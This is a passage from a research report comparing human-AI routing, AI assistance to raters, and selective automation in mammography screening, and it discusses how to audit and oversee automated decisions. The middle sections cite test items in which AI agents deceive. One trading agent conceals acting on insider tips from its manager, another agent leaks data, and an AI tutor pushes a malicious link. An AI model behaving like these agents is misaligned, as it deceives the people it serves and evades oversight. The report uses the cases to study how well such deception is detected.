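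The researchers then tested whether real routers could achieve this potential gain. One rule chose whichever side was more confident. Another chose the human answer when the AI's confidence was below a threshold, and a third used both confidence scores to predict how likely each side was to be right. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, recalibration method and human-AI pairing. For each combination, they took the rule that did best on the test data, which favours the routers. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sides alone.

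A router can do worse than the better side because it replaces some of that side's right answers with the other side's wrong ones. Some routers did slightly better than the better side, although the average doesn't show this. Across all 3,163 test items, the best rule for combining Sonnet with unaided people was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. This gain was statistically significant, but a perfect router would have gained 12 percentage points.

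### Why the first result did not carry over

Routing worked for Jain and colleagues because, on the sentences where the AI was unsure, its accuracy fell much further than people's did. The next table compares this with the results for roughly the tenth of each dataset on which Xu and colleagues' AI was least confident.

| | All items: AI | All items: human vote | Least confident items: AI | Least confident items: human vote |
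|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 37.7% | 35.2% |

In Xu and colleagues' study, the AI's confidence identified items it was likely to get wrong, but people did no better than the AI on those items, so sending them to people gained almost nothing.

In Shi and colleagues' data, overlapping errors left people fewer chances to correct Sonnet. If the human vote and Sonnet had erred independently, the vote would have been right and Sonnet wrong on 0.625 × 0.347 = 21.7% of items. The actual figure was 12.7%. Measuring each side's accuracy separately would not reveal this difference, which is why Peng and colleagues stress the need for data on both sides' answers to the same cases.

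Errors still overlapped less between people and a model than between two models. The correlation was 0.41 between Sonnet and people, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A perfect router would have gained more from pairing either model with people than from pairing the two models. In these tests, a second AI rater would therefore have been a worse source of corrections than people, even if it was more accurate on average.

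Confidence was also a poor guide on some of the tasks that matter most for safety. Xu and colleagues compared 39 ways of measuring GPT-5-mini's confidence. On 191 items from all the task types, the best had an AUROC of 0.81. On 306 transcripts that might contain deception, all 39 had AUROCs close to 0.50 (chance), which recalibration cannot fix.

Errors in the answer key may explain part of this failure. In transcripts from SHADE-Arena, one of their sources, Xu and colleagues counted an AI agent as deceptive only if it completed its hidden task. An agent that tried to leak data and failed would be labelled innocent, and a model that confidently called it suspicious would be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues also used SHADE-Arena, and found a transcript labelled innocent in which the agent had leaked data, as the model described.

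In Shi and colleagues' study, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Agreement among the three human raters, used as a measure of human confidence, had an AUROC of 0.64. Recalibrating on all the tasks together reduced the overall calibration error to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the error within each dataset remained between 0.14 and 0.18. The overall error is lower because overconfidence on one task can offset underconfidence on another, so a developer that uses a router for a single task gets the larger error.

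Repeated AI answers could agree and still be wrong, a weakness Ding also found on science questions. Some of the robot tasks were unsafe, and people often correctly refused them when a model did not. On 39 of these, all five of Sonnet's answers gave the same wrong decision, so the router that chose the more confident side kept Sonnet's answer. Across the three datasets on deception and unsafe actions, this router and one based on the content of the question each missed about 59% of the available human corrections. On the other five datasets, they missed only 3% or 4%.

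Shi and colleagues trained an add-on to the open model Qwen3.5-9B to predict whether the model's answers were right. On safety items from Xu and colleagues' study, the add-on had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for agreement among five answers. When Shi and colleagues used it to route items in their own study, the results beat both Qwen and people on some datasets, but not consistently.

The content-based router was designed to avoid using confidence. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people were good at spotting social manipulation, such as an assistant coaxing out a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at spotting suspicious links. Shi and colleagues gave a language model rules based on these and similar patterns and asked it to choose who should answer each question. Compared with the AI alone, the router scored about five points higher on one deception dataset and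 about seven points lower on a cultural knowledge dataset. On average, it did no better than the AI, evidently because patterns seen in some tasks did not hold in others.

The original result seems to hold up somewhat better on tasks like the original one. Both later studies included FACTS Search, a set of factual questions that people can answer by searching the web. In Xu and colleagues' study, routing raised accuracy on these questions from 86.7% to 88.3%, a gain of only three questions. In Shi and colleagues' study, the best rule raised accuracy from 81.2% for Sonnet alone to 86.2%, but brought no real gain with Gemini, which was already right 89.2% of the time. Still, an ordinary person with a search engine can correct a wrong fact more easily than a wrong answer in organic chemistry, and the three studies used few experts as raters.

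### Assistance that removes corrections

Assistance could increase the potential gain from combining human and AI judgement by helping people catch errors they would otherwise miss. In the two later studies, though, assistance mostly helped people agree with the AI when it was right.

Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the items where it was least confident. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's main answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, but only the first gain was statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, 61% of responses adopted one of its suggestions. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. Jain and colleagues' definition requires people to be less accurate with help than without it, so this would not count,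 because accuracy on these items did not fall.

Their second method divided each question into smaller ones, nine on average. The AI answered those it was confident about, passed the others to a person, and then combined the answers. This helped with questions that required several separate facts, but it answered none of the test's 17 deception items correctly. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI divided the task into ten questions about gardening, such as how to remove weeds. None of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so even an expert who answered all ten perfectly could not have caught the deception.

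Shi and colleagues adapted both methods. They showed people Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, without its confidence. They also used Gemini to split tasks into smaller questions, with instructions to keep the purpose of the task in view. The table compares the human vote with and without each kind of help.

| Human vote | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
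| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Shown three answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| Given smaller questions by Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

With Gemini's help, people were right slightly more often overall but corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors. With Sonnet's help, overall accuracy barely changed, but the opportunity fell from 12.7% of items to about 7%. In both cases, the human ratings became a less useful check on the AI, which a developer that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed.

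One item shows how giving raters an AI's suggestions can undo the benefit of routing. An AI trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips, then told its manager that it had considered the tips but had not acted on them directly. The answer key counts this message as not deceptive because it discloses the tips, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet labelled it deceptive, as did all three people who saw its suggestions, although they were less sure than the unaided raters. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to send the item to people, but this would have corrected the error only if they had not seen Sonnet's suggestion.

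These comparisons are observational, so they do not prove that the assistance caused the change. Shi and colleagues collected the ratings in separate studies over a month and could not establish that people had been randomly assigned to them. Some groups were small, with only 11 people providing all the unaided ratings on robot tasks, compared with 43 for the version with smaller questions. Each method used a different AI, so the effect of the method cannot be separated from that of the model.

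On the two datasets of factual questions, the AI model that the researchers compared people with could search the web, but the AI assistant that helped people could not. People who saw three answers from the assistant did 26.3 points worse on FACTS Search than people without help, probably in part because the assistant's answers were worse than the comparison model's.

Still, corrections fell by a similar amount with two different methods and models. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in a better-controlled comparison when they showed raters the AI's reasoning and labels. The 2026 studies did not test showing people evidence without a verdict, which Shi and colleagues now consider a promising place to start. They also suggest asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. They recommend testing both ideas on cases where the AI is confidently wrong, since routing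 by confidence would never send those cases to people.

### Over-reliance and under-response

These raters seem to have trusted the AI too much, while the lay fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave it too little weight. Both groups were mostly online workers checking facts or answering similar questions, so the difference needs explaining.

Part of the difference between the two findings comes from what the researchers measured. Jain and colleagues looked for over-reliance only on sentences the AI got wrong, all of them from the group where it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave the AI across all statements, including many on which it was nearly certain and people should have followed it. Someone who gives an AI moderate weight whatever its confidence will trust it too much on uncertain cases and too little on confident ones. The raters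 who saw the AI's reasoning and labels still rejected the right label about 14% of the time, so the same people both over-relied and under-relied on the AI.

The displays also differed. Agarwal and colleagues' participants saw only a probability, while Jain and colleagues' raters could see a written argument with quotations and a verdict. An argument can persuade someone who would ignore a number, because it gives them reasons to abandon their own answer. But this can't be the whole explanation, since a label with a confidence score also led to some over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' study.

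Another cause may be that people double-count evidence they share with the AI, as in Amin and colleagues' theory. Jain and colleagues' raters could search the same web as the AI. A rater who found a misleading page and then saw the AI cite it might count that page twice and become more confident in a wrong answer. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the AI's information overlapped little with people's, so double-counting would have done less harm.

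Money probably explains little of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues paid for each right answer, but over-reliance persisted in Jain and colleagues' study when they offered a bonus for accuracy. Neither study varied the type of display, the difficulty of the cases and the overlap in evidence separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A developer can find out which problem its raters have by collecting ratings with and without the AI's help on items with known answers. It can then compare accuracy at each level of confidence, separately for items where the AI was right and items where it was wrong.

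## Automating the confident cases in breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening has produced some of the largest tests of selective automation in work where errors can cause serious harm. Few scans show cancer and many are easy to read, so a system that decided the easy ones on its own could save radiologists a lot of time. But if it wrongly clears a scan, a woman with cancer goes untreated.

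European programmes usually rely on double reading, in which two radiologists examine every scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German programme, where the two radiologists read independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the scan with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound. Of every 1,000 women in the study, the programme recalled about 42 and diagnosed breast cancer in six.

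Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom screening identifies, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall. Specificity is fairly easy to estimate because nearly all the women are healthy. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it depends on cancers that nobody found at the time. Some of these appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. A study without follow-up can compare how many cancers two methods detect, but not how many they miss.

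### Labels and alerts on scans that people still read

Eisemann and colleagues' study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The software, from the Berlin company Vara, scores how suspicious each scan looks and applies two cut-offs. It labels the 57% of scans below the lower cut-off "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the 1.5% above the upper cut-off, it shows nothing at first. If the radiologist then calls the scan unsuspicious, the software shows an alert with the suspicious region marked, and the radiologist can accept or reject it. It gives no prediction on the remaining scans. PRAIM therefore combined a very coarse display of the model's confidence with withheld advice.

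After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. With the software, they also recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3), but this difference could be due to chance. The alerts led to 204 of the 1,679 diagnoses in the AI group. Radiologists rejected about half of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and only follow-up can show how many rejections were mistakes.

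The additional cancers found included about 0.6 cases per 1,000 women of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them can lead to unnecessary treatment.

Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans in the AI group that the software had labelled normal. To find them, they recalled 1,905 women, or about 95 for each cancer. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 such scans, a higher rate (0.23 per 1,000 against 0.13). The label might have made radiologists less careful, since they spent a median of 16 seconds on labelled scans, compared with 30 on scans without a prediction. But they recalled about the same share of women in both groups, and the numbers of cancers are small.

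Scans were also not randomly assigned to the groups. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each scan, and some read the "normal" scans with it and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. This switching left more of the cancers in the control group, so the researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that gave most weight to scans with a similar chance of being in either group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported difference depends on the correction. A placebo test found almost no remaining bias, but random assignment would have provided stronger evidence.

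### A score that sets the number of readers

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and on scans that scored 8 or higher they could also see marks on suspicious regions. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

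The score sorted the scans well. These are the results for the women in the AI group among the first 80,000 participants:

| Risk score | Radiologists per scan | Scans | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The developers designed the scale so that each score would cover about a tenth of scans, but only 7% of the Swedish scans scored 10. As a result, fewer women got a second reader than expected from the design.

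*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for the whole trial. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI support (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 without it (5.0 per 1,000). AI support reduced the number of readings by 44% and did not significantly raise the recall rate.

A year later, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the follow-up results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. This ruled out a rise of more than 20%, which was the trial's main test, but the apparent fall could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

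The rise in sensitivity comes mostly from the 76 additional cancers that radiologists found at screening in the AI group, and little from the 11 fewer that appeared afterwards. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so sensitivity was 338 / (338 + 82) in the AI group and 262 / (262 + 93) in the other. Random assignment should have put about equally many cancers in each group, so many of the additional ones would probably have come to light after the follow-up ended, or never. Finding a cancer early may help the woman if it would have come to light later, but does not help if it never would have.

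The trial tested the score, the marks and the recall instruction together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Radiologists also read every scan. Lång and colleagues' figures suggest that clearing all scans that scored 1 to 7 without a reading would have saved another 30,464 readings, about two-thirds of those that remained, and missed six of the 244 cancers.

### Clearing low-risk scans unread

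Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested this step in Córdoba, Spain, with 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, every scan went through ordinary double reading without AI and through a second strategy, in which Transpara cleared the 19,917 scans that scored 1 to 7 and two radiologists read the remaining 11,384 with AI support.

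The AI strategy reduced the number of readings by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. It raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recall from 4.8% to 5.5%. The relative rise in recall was 14.8%, exceeding the 5% limit the researchers had set in advance. The strategy led to about 220 more recalls and 30 more detected cancers, or about one cancer for every seven additional recalls, which is roughly the same ratio as for ordinary recalls.

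Because both strategies assessed the same women, differences between two groups of women can't explain the result. The design also shows which cancers each strategy found:

| | AI strategy found it | AI strategy missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading found it | 174 | 24 |
| Double reading missed it | 54 | Unknown |

Of the 24 cancers that double reading caught and the AI strategy missed, 11 were in scans that the system had cleared automatically. The other 13 were in scans that radiologists read with AI support and did not act on.

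Of the 11 cancers in cleared scans, nine were in women who had tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from many X-ray images, and two were in women who had ordinary mammograms. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI strategy cut readings by 62.1% for mammograms and 65.5% for tomosynthesis. These figures imply that the system cleared about 0.2 known cancers per 1,000 cleared mammograms, the same rate as in MASAI's low-risk group, and about one per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis scans. These counts of cancers are tiny, and radiologists may simply have found more of the subtle cancers with tomosynthesis, but a hospital still shouldn't assume that a cut-off tested on one kind of scan is equally safe on another.

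### A low risk score and a certain prediction

The Córdoba system cleared scans because their cancer scores were low, but a low score is not quite the same as a certain prediction. The score estimates how likely a scan is to show cancer, while an uncertainty estimate indicates how far to trust that score. In RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the researcher Sarah Verboom explains that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the score is not always a good guide to certainty.

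The choice also affects who deals with the likely cancers. A system that routes by risk sends all of them to radiologists, while one that routes by certainty can clear some women and recall others without involving a radiologist.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a system of this second kind with an earlier version of the PRAIM software. Vara funded the work. The researchers used most of their 1,193,197 past German scans to develop the model and tested it on 21,667 scans from the same sites and 82,851 from two new ones. They counted the model as confident on a scan if its cancer score was below a lower cut-off or above an upper one. The simulation used the model's answer on those scans and the radiologist's original answer on the rest.

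| At the two new sites | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI on confident scans, radiologist on the rest | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was less accurate than a radiologist overall, but the two together were more accurate than either alone because the AI's errors were concentrated in the middle of the scale. The system correctly cleared 63% of the healthy women's scans. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, points out that the comparison is with a single radiologist, whereas the German programme uses two.

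In *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, Verboom and colleagues tested a system on 41,469 past scans from Utrecht. The system measured uncertainty separately from the cancer score and had a threshold for each. If uncertainty was above its threshold, two radiologists read the scan whatever its score. Otherwise, the system used the score alone to decide whether to recall the woman. The researchers set both thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

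They tried eight measures of uncertainty. The best was the entropy of the cancer probability for the most suspicious region in the scan. Entropy is highest when the probability is 50% and approaches zero as the probability nears 0% or 100%. So Verboom's method is more like Leibig's than it sounds, because both treat predictions near either end of a scale as certain. The main difference is that Verboom's method measured uncertainty in a single region but based the recall decision on a score for the whole scan.

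The system decided 38% of scans by itself and sent the rest to radiologists. This approach found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with 6.7 for double reading, and recalled almost the same share of women. The model had an AUROC of 0.96 on scans with low uncertainty, compared with 0.87 on the others. One scan with an invasive cancer scored too low for a recall, but its uncertainty was high enough for the system to send it to radiologists. The system cleared another scan with low uncertainty even though screening had found a cancer in it. One of the two original radiologists had also called that scan normal.

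When the researchers ignored uncertainty and sent radiologists only the scans with the highest cancer scores, radiologists had to read 91.1% of the scans to match double reading on detection and recall. In Córdoba, they read only 36%. Differences between the models may explain much of this gap. Radiologists in Córdoba also found new cancers in the scans they read, which could offset cancers missed in cleared scans, but the simulation had no way to include such findings.

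The AI alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions, but Verboom notes that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their scan. She suggests that radiologists could also review the scans the AI flags for recall. This would add little work, since recalls are rare, and the AI would then decide alone only when it clears a scan.

An earlier paper, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023), simulated learning to defer with CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). On British screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading while missing the same share of cancers. Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop the system, describes the medical settings as hypothetical.

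### How radiologists read the scans that are left

These simulations all reuse decisions that radiologists made while reading an ordinary mix of scans, so they make the fixed-human assumption common in research on deferral. But once a system clears the low-risk scans, the ones left for radiologists are harder and include a higher proportion of cancers. In Córdoba, the two strategies together found about eight cancers per 1,000 women. The scans left for radiologists under the AI strategy included at least 21 per 1,000.

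A change like this can reasonably alter a decision about the same image. Suppose a shadow multiplies the odds of cancer by 20. If eight in 1,000 women have cancer, the shadow raises the chance to about 14%. If 21 in 1,000 do, it raises the chance to about 30%. A radiologist who recalls women with a chance above 20% would recall this woman only in the second case. But if the AI already used the shadow to score the scan, the radiologist would be counting it twice, as radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment seemed to do.

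MASAI's designers wanted to use such an effect. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists who knew the risk score to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The trial's results are consistent with this, but the marks and the instruction to recall the top 1% could also have produced them.

Simulations can also give the wrong idea of how automation will affect recall. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports a simulation on 122,969 Norwegian scans. Clearing scans with scores of 1 to 5 reduced recall from 3.2% to 2.6% and detection from 0.61% to 0.60%. Clearing those with scores up to 9 reduced recall to 1.2% and detection to 0.53%. Neither rate could have risen, because clearing a scan could remove a recall or a detected cancer but not add one, and the simulation kept the original decisions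 on the remaining scans.

Eisemann and colleagues ran a similar calculation on the PRAIM data. If the system had cleared every scan labelled normal, recall would have been 15% lower than in the control group and detection still 16.7% higher. In Córdoba, where radiologists did read only the remaining scans, recall rose by 15%. They recalled about 15% of the women whose scans they read.

The changed mix probably isn't the whole explanation. In Córdoba, recall rose by 1.3 percentage points for ordinary mammograms but stayed about the same for tomosynthesis, even though the system cleared a similar share of both. The radiologists also had AI support, which may have drawn their attention to more findings on mammograms. An experiment could separate these causes by showing radiologists the same scans in an ordinary mix and in a high-risk one, with and without AI support, but none of these studies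 did this.

Routing by certainty may have less effect on how common cancer is among the scans radiologists read. In Verboom's data, cancer was about as common among the uncertain scans (8.6 per 1,000) as among the certain ones (9.8), because the AI decided likely cancers as well as likely normal scans. The uncertain scans would still be harder to read, since they more often showed dense breasts, in which cancers are difficult to see, and the AI did much worse on them. Reading only such scans might be more tiring or take longer per scan, so a 38% cut in scans may not save 38% of the time.

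PRAIM shows how hard such behaviour is to predict. The researchers had not expected radiologists to read the "normal" scans in one program and the rest in another, and a simulation based on past decisions would not have predicted it either.

### Cancers that every reading misses

The bottom-right cell of the Córdoba table is unknown because neither strategy found those cancers. Follow-up could reveal some of them, but it could not compare the strategies in the usual way, by counting interval cancers. Doctors could treat a cancer that either strategy found, so it could not appear later as an interval cancer that the other had missed. Double reading found the cancers of the 11 women whose scans the AI strategy cleared, but a programme that relied on that strategy would have sent them home undiagnosed. The paired design also can't show whether finding the 54 additional cancers would lead to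 fewer interval cancers.

A larger limitation of Leibig's simulation is that it included only cancers that screening had found. The 87.2% sensitivity for one radiologist is therefore a share of those cancers, and a cancer that everyone missed did not affect the AI's results, whether or not the AI would have found it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, and found a sensitivity of 43.7% for the first reader and 54.1% for the AI. The readers and programmes differ, but much of the gap between 87% and 44% probably comes from counting cancers that appeared later. Verboom's data included interval cancers, but only 34.

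MASAI randomly assigned women and followed them for two years, so it provides the best evidence here on missed cancers, but a radiologist read every scan. The strategy tested in the Córdoba study left scans unread, but no separate group of women depended on that strategy alone. A trial that randomly assigned women to such a strategy and followed them for missed cancers would need to be large. For example, if clearing scans unread added 0.5 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a group of 50,000 would have about 25 more than the roughly 90 expected from MASAI's figures.

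A cut-off can also go out of date while a programme waits for follow-up results. When researchers ran Google's system on 9,266 current cases at 12 British sites, without letting it affect care, the data had shifted enough that they needed to recalibrate the thresholds. A programme can see within weeks that its system is clearing 70% of scans instead of 60%, but it may take years to learn whether the additional 10% contained cancers.

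## What human oversight each design leaves

Screening studies compare designs mainly by how many cancers they find and how many readings they need. Neither measure reflects how well people can stop the system's mistakes. That depends on who has authority over a case, which errors a person can catch, whether they have the time and skill to catch them, and whether failures become visible.

| Test | Confidence display | Withheld advice | Selective automation |
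|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A person decides every case | A person decides every case | A person decides deferred cases, and whoever sets the threshold controls the rest |
| Errors a person can catch | Any, given a reason to doubt the model | Any, with no wrong suggestion to resist on uncertain cases | Those on deferred cases, and others only later |
| Time and skill | Least time per case, always with the model's help | As many cases, some decided without help | Most time per case, but no practice on easy ones |
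| Visible failures | When staff overrule the model or learn the outcome | The same | Only if someone checks the automated cases |

### A person on every case

With a confidence display, a person reviews every case and so has a chance to catch every error. In the hypothetical workload of 1,000 cases, the reviewer sees all 40 errors the model made with high confidence, whereas nobody sees them under selective automation. The reviewer can also act immediately on information the model lacks, such as a recent change of scanner.

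The main weakness is that approval can become routine. Suppose a proper check takes five minutes and always finds any error. If the model is wrong on one confident case in 20, the reviewer spends 100 minutes for each error found. If the model improves until it is wrong on one in 100, finding each error takes more than eight hours. It therefore becomes harder to keep people checking as the model improves. The raters in Shi and colleagues' study corrected fewer of the AI's errors when they had its help.

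The reviewer's authority can also be weaker than it looks, because overruling a model may carry a legal risk. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3% when the case involved no AI and 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. It fell to 48.8% when people learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits has a reason to accept flags, although a record of how often the AI is wrong may offer some protection. A low confidence score might also protect the radiologist, but the experiment did not test this.

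An organisation can test whether its reviewers are checking the model's answers by planting cases with known wrong answers and removing them before they take effect. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. If reviewers accept 45 of 50 planted errors, they are rarely using their authority to overrule the model. The rate at which they overrule it is a poorer test, because it can fall either when the model improves or when reviewers stop checking.

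### No answer to copy

Withholding doubtful answers prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. On the 200 uncertain cases in the invented workload, the person must decide without a suggestion. This helps most when the model's doubtful answers are often wrong and the person works from the same evidence as the model, which would make a wrong suggestion look convincing.

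But a missing answer can mislead too, as may have happened when clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study missed more of the treatments that patients needed. The design also does nothing about the other 800 cases, so the 40 confident errors among them still reach the reviewer as ordinary advice. Those errors may be more persuasive if the reviewer knows that the system withholds its weaker answers. In the personal finance experiment, self-rated experts accepted more advice after the AI had sometimes abstained. This helped them because all the advice was good, but it would be over-reliance if they responded the same way to a confident error.

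### Attention for the cases that need it

Because attention is limited, selective automation gives staff fewer cases to review. In the invented workload, they have five times as long for each one, and they can judge it without a proposed answer to approve. In Córdoba, a strategy of this kind found more cancers with 64% fewer readings. The organisation also knows that no person has checked the automated cases, so it has a reason to look for errors in some other way. That gap in checking is less obvious with a display that nobody reads carefully.

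Acting on the model's uncertainty shifts authority over most cases from the staff who know the work to whoever sets the confidence threshold, which is a weakness of this design. That may be a manager or a supplier, who may never see a case. Catching errors the model makes with high confidence then depends almost entirely on safeguards outside the ordinary workflow.

### Loss of skill

People can only catch errors if they stay able to do the work themselves. The best-known evidence that AI can erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the live video. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study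 covers only procedures done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have come to rely on the software to direct their attention. But the study was observational, so the patients examined without AI could have differed between the two periods. The doctors also did more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first), so fatigue could explain part of the fall. Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill, and the study can't show whether the doctors would have recovered it.

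The finding applies most directly to confidence displays, because the doctors still did every procedure with the AI's suggestions in view. But the software only marked places on a screen and did not show how sure it was. A display that did might do less harm if it made people more alert to doubtful cases. Withholding advice when the model is uncertain gives people regular practice at deciding alone, which could slow the loss of skill, but only on those kinds of case.

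Selective automation raises a different problem, which the colonoscopy study did not test. A radiologist who reads only deferred scans gets plenty of practice on hard ones but may lose a sense of what an ordinary scan looks like. Trainees usually learn on easy cases, and they would have none to learn on. If the organisation has to switch the system off, staff must read all 1,000 cases instead of the 200 deferred ones, including the kinds they no longer read.

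### Auditing what nobody saw

The most basic safeguard is a random audit. Suppose an organisation picks 300 automated cases at random, has people check them, and finds no error. If the true error rate were p, the chance of drawing 300 correct cases would be:

(1 − p)^300

If the true error rate were 0.99%, a sample of this size would contain no errors 5% of the time. With any higher error rate, it would contain at least one error more than 95% of the time. The clean audit therefore puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For any clean audit, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked.

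| Cases checked, with no error found | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors this allows in 100,000 automated cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 10 |

If the auditors find one error among the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

An audit of 300 cases can show that a system for sorting invoices works well enough, but it will probably miss rare, severe errors. If one automated case in 10,000 contains a potentially fatal error, the audit has only a 3% chance of including such a case. In Córdoba, the system cleared 19,917 scans, 11 of which showed cancers that double reading caught. A random sample of 300 would have had about a 15% chance of including any of those 11.

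The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every error. If they notice only half, a clean audit of 300 puts the error rate below 2%, not 1%. Auditors are likely to notice more errors if they give their own answer before seeing the model's, for the same reason that withholding a doubtful answer can help.

An organisation can audit a sample of the cases the model would decide by mixing them, unlabelled, into the ordinary staff queue and holding the model's decisions until a person has read the cases. Staff can then catch the model's errors before they do harm. They also keep some practice on easy cases, and would no longer assume that every case they see is hard. The organisation learns how accurate staff are on these cases, which it needs to know to set the threshold.

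Auditors can find more errors by concentrating on cases just above the threshold, but they still have to check some of the most confident ones, since a model can be certain and wrong. If they check 10% of the cases near the threshold and 1% of the rest, they should count each error in the first group as 10 and each in the second as 100 to estimate the total number of errors. A single error among the most confident cases then adds 100 to the estimate, so they need to check a reasonable number of those cases.

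### Reopening cases, alarms and thresholds

A right to reopen lets the person affected by an automated decision ask for a human one. This brings in information that neither the model nor an auditor has, such as an applicant's knowledge that a recorded debt belongs to someone else. The right helps only with errors that people notice and want to correct. A borrower who wrongly gets a loan won't complain, and a woman whose scan the system wrongly cleared doesn't know about the error. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

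Alarms that detect changes in the data can work much faster than audits, since they don't require knowing the correct answer to each case. A system that normally automates 80% of cases should automate about 800 of every 1,000. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 13. A week with 850 of 1,000 cases automated is about four standard deviations above normal, which would almost never happen by chance. Staff could then look for a cause, such as a new scanner or a software update.

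An alarm based on changes in a model's confidence scores can't show whether accuracy has changed. It may go off because the new cases are easier, and it won't go off if the model becomes less accurate but its confidence scores look the same. The organisation therefore still needs audits to check accuracy. It also needs enough staff to take over when the alarm goes off, because the alarm is of little use if the organisation can only keep the system running.

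The fourth safeguard is that people set the thresholds. A threshold reflects a judgement about how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm, and a hospital cannot leave that judgement to the model or its supplier. Those who set the threshold should record their reasons and test it on cases they did not use to choose it. Someone other than the manager who benefits from a shorter queue should have to approve any change, because a small adjustment can remove thousands of cases from human review without anyone noticing.

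### Utah's prescribing pilots
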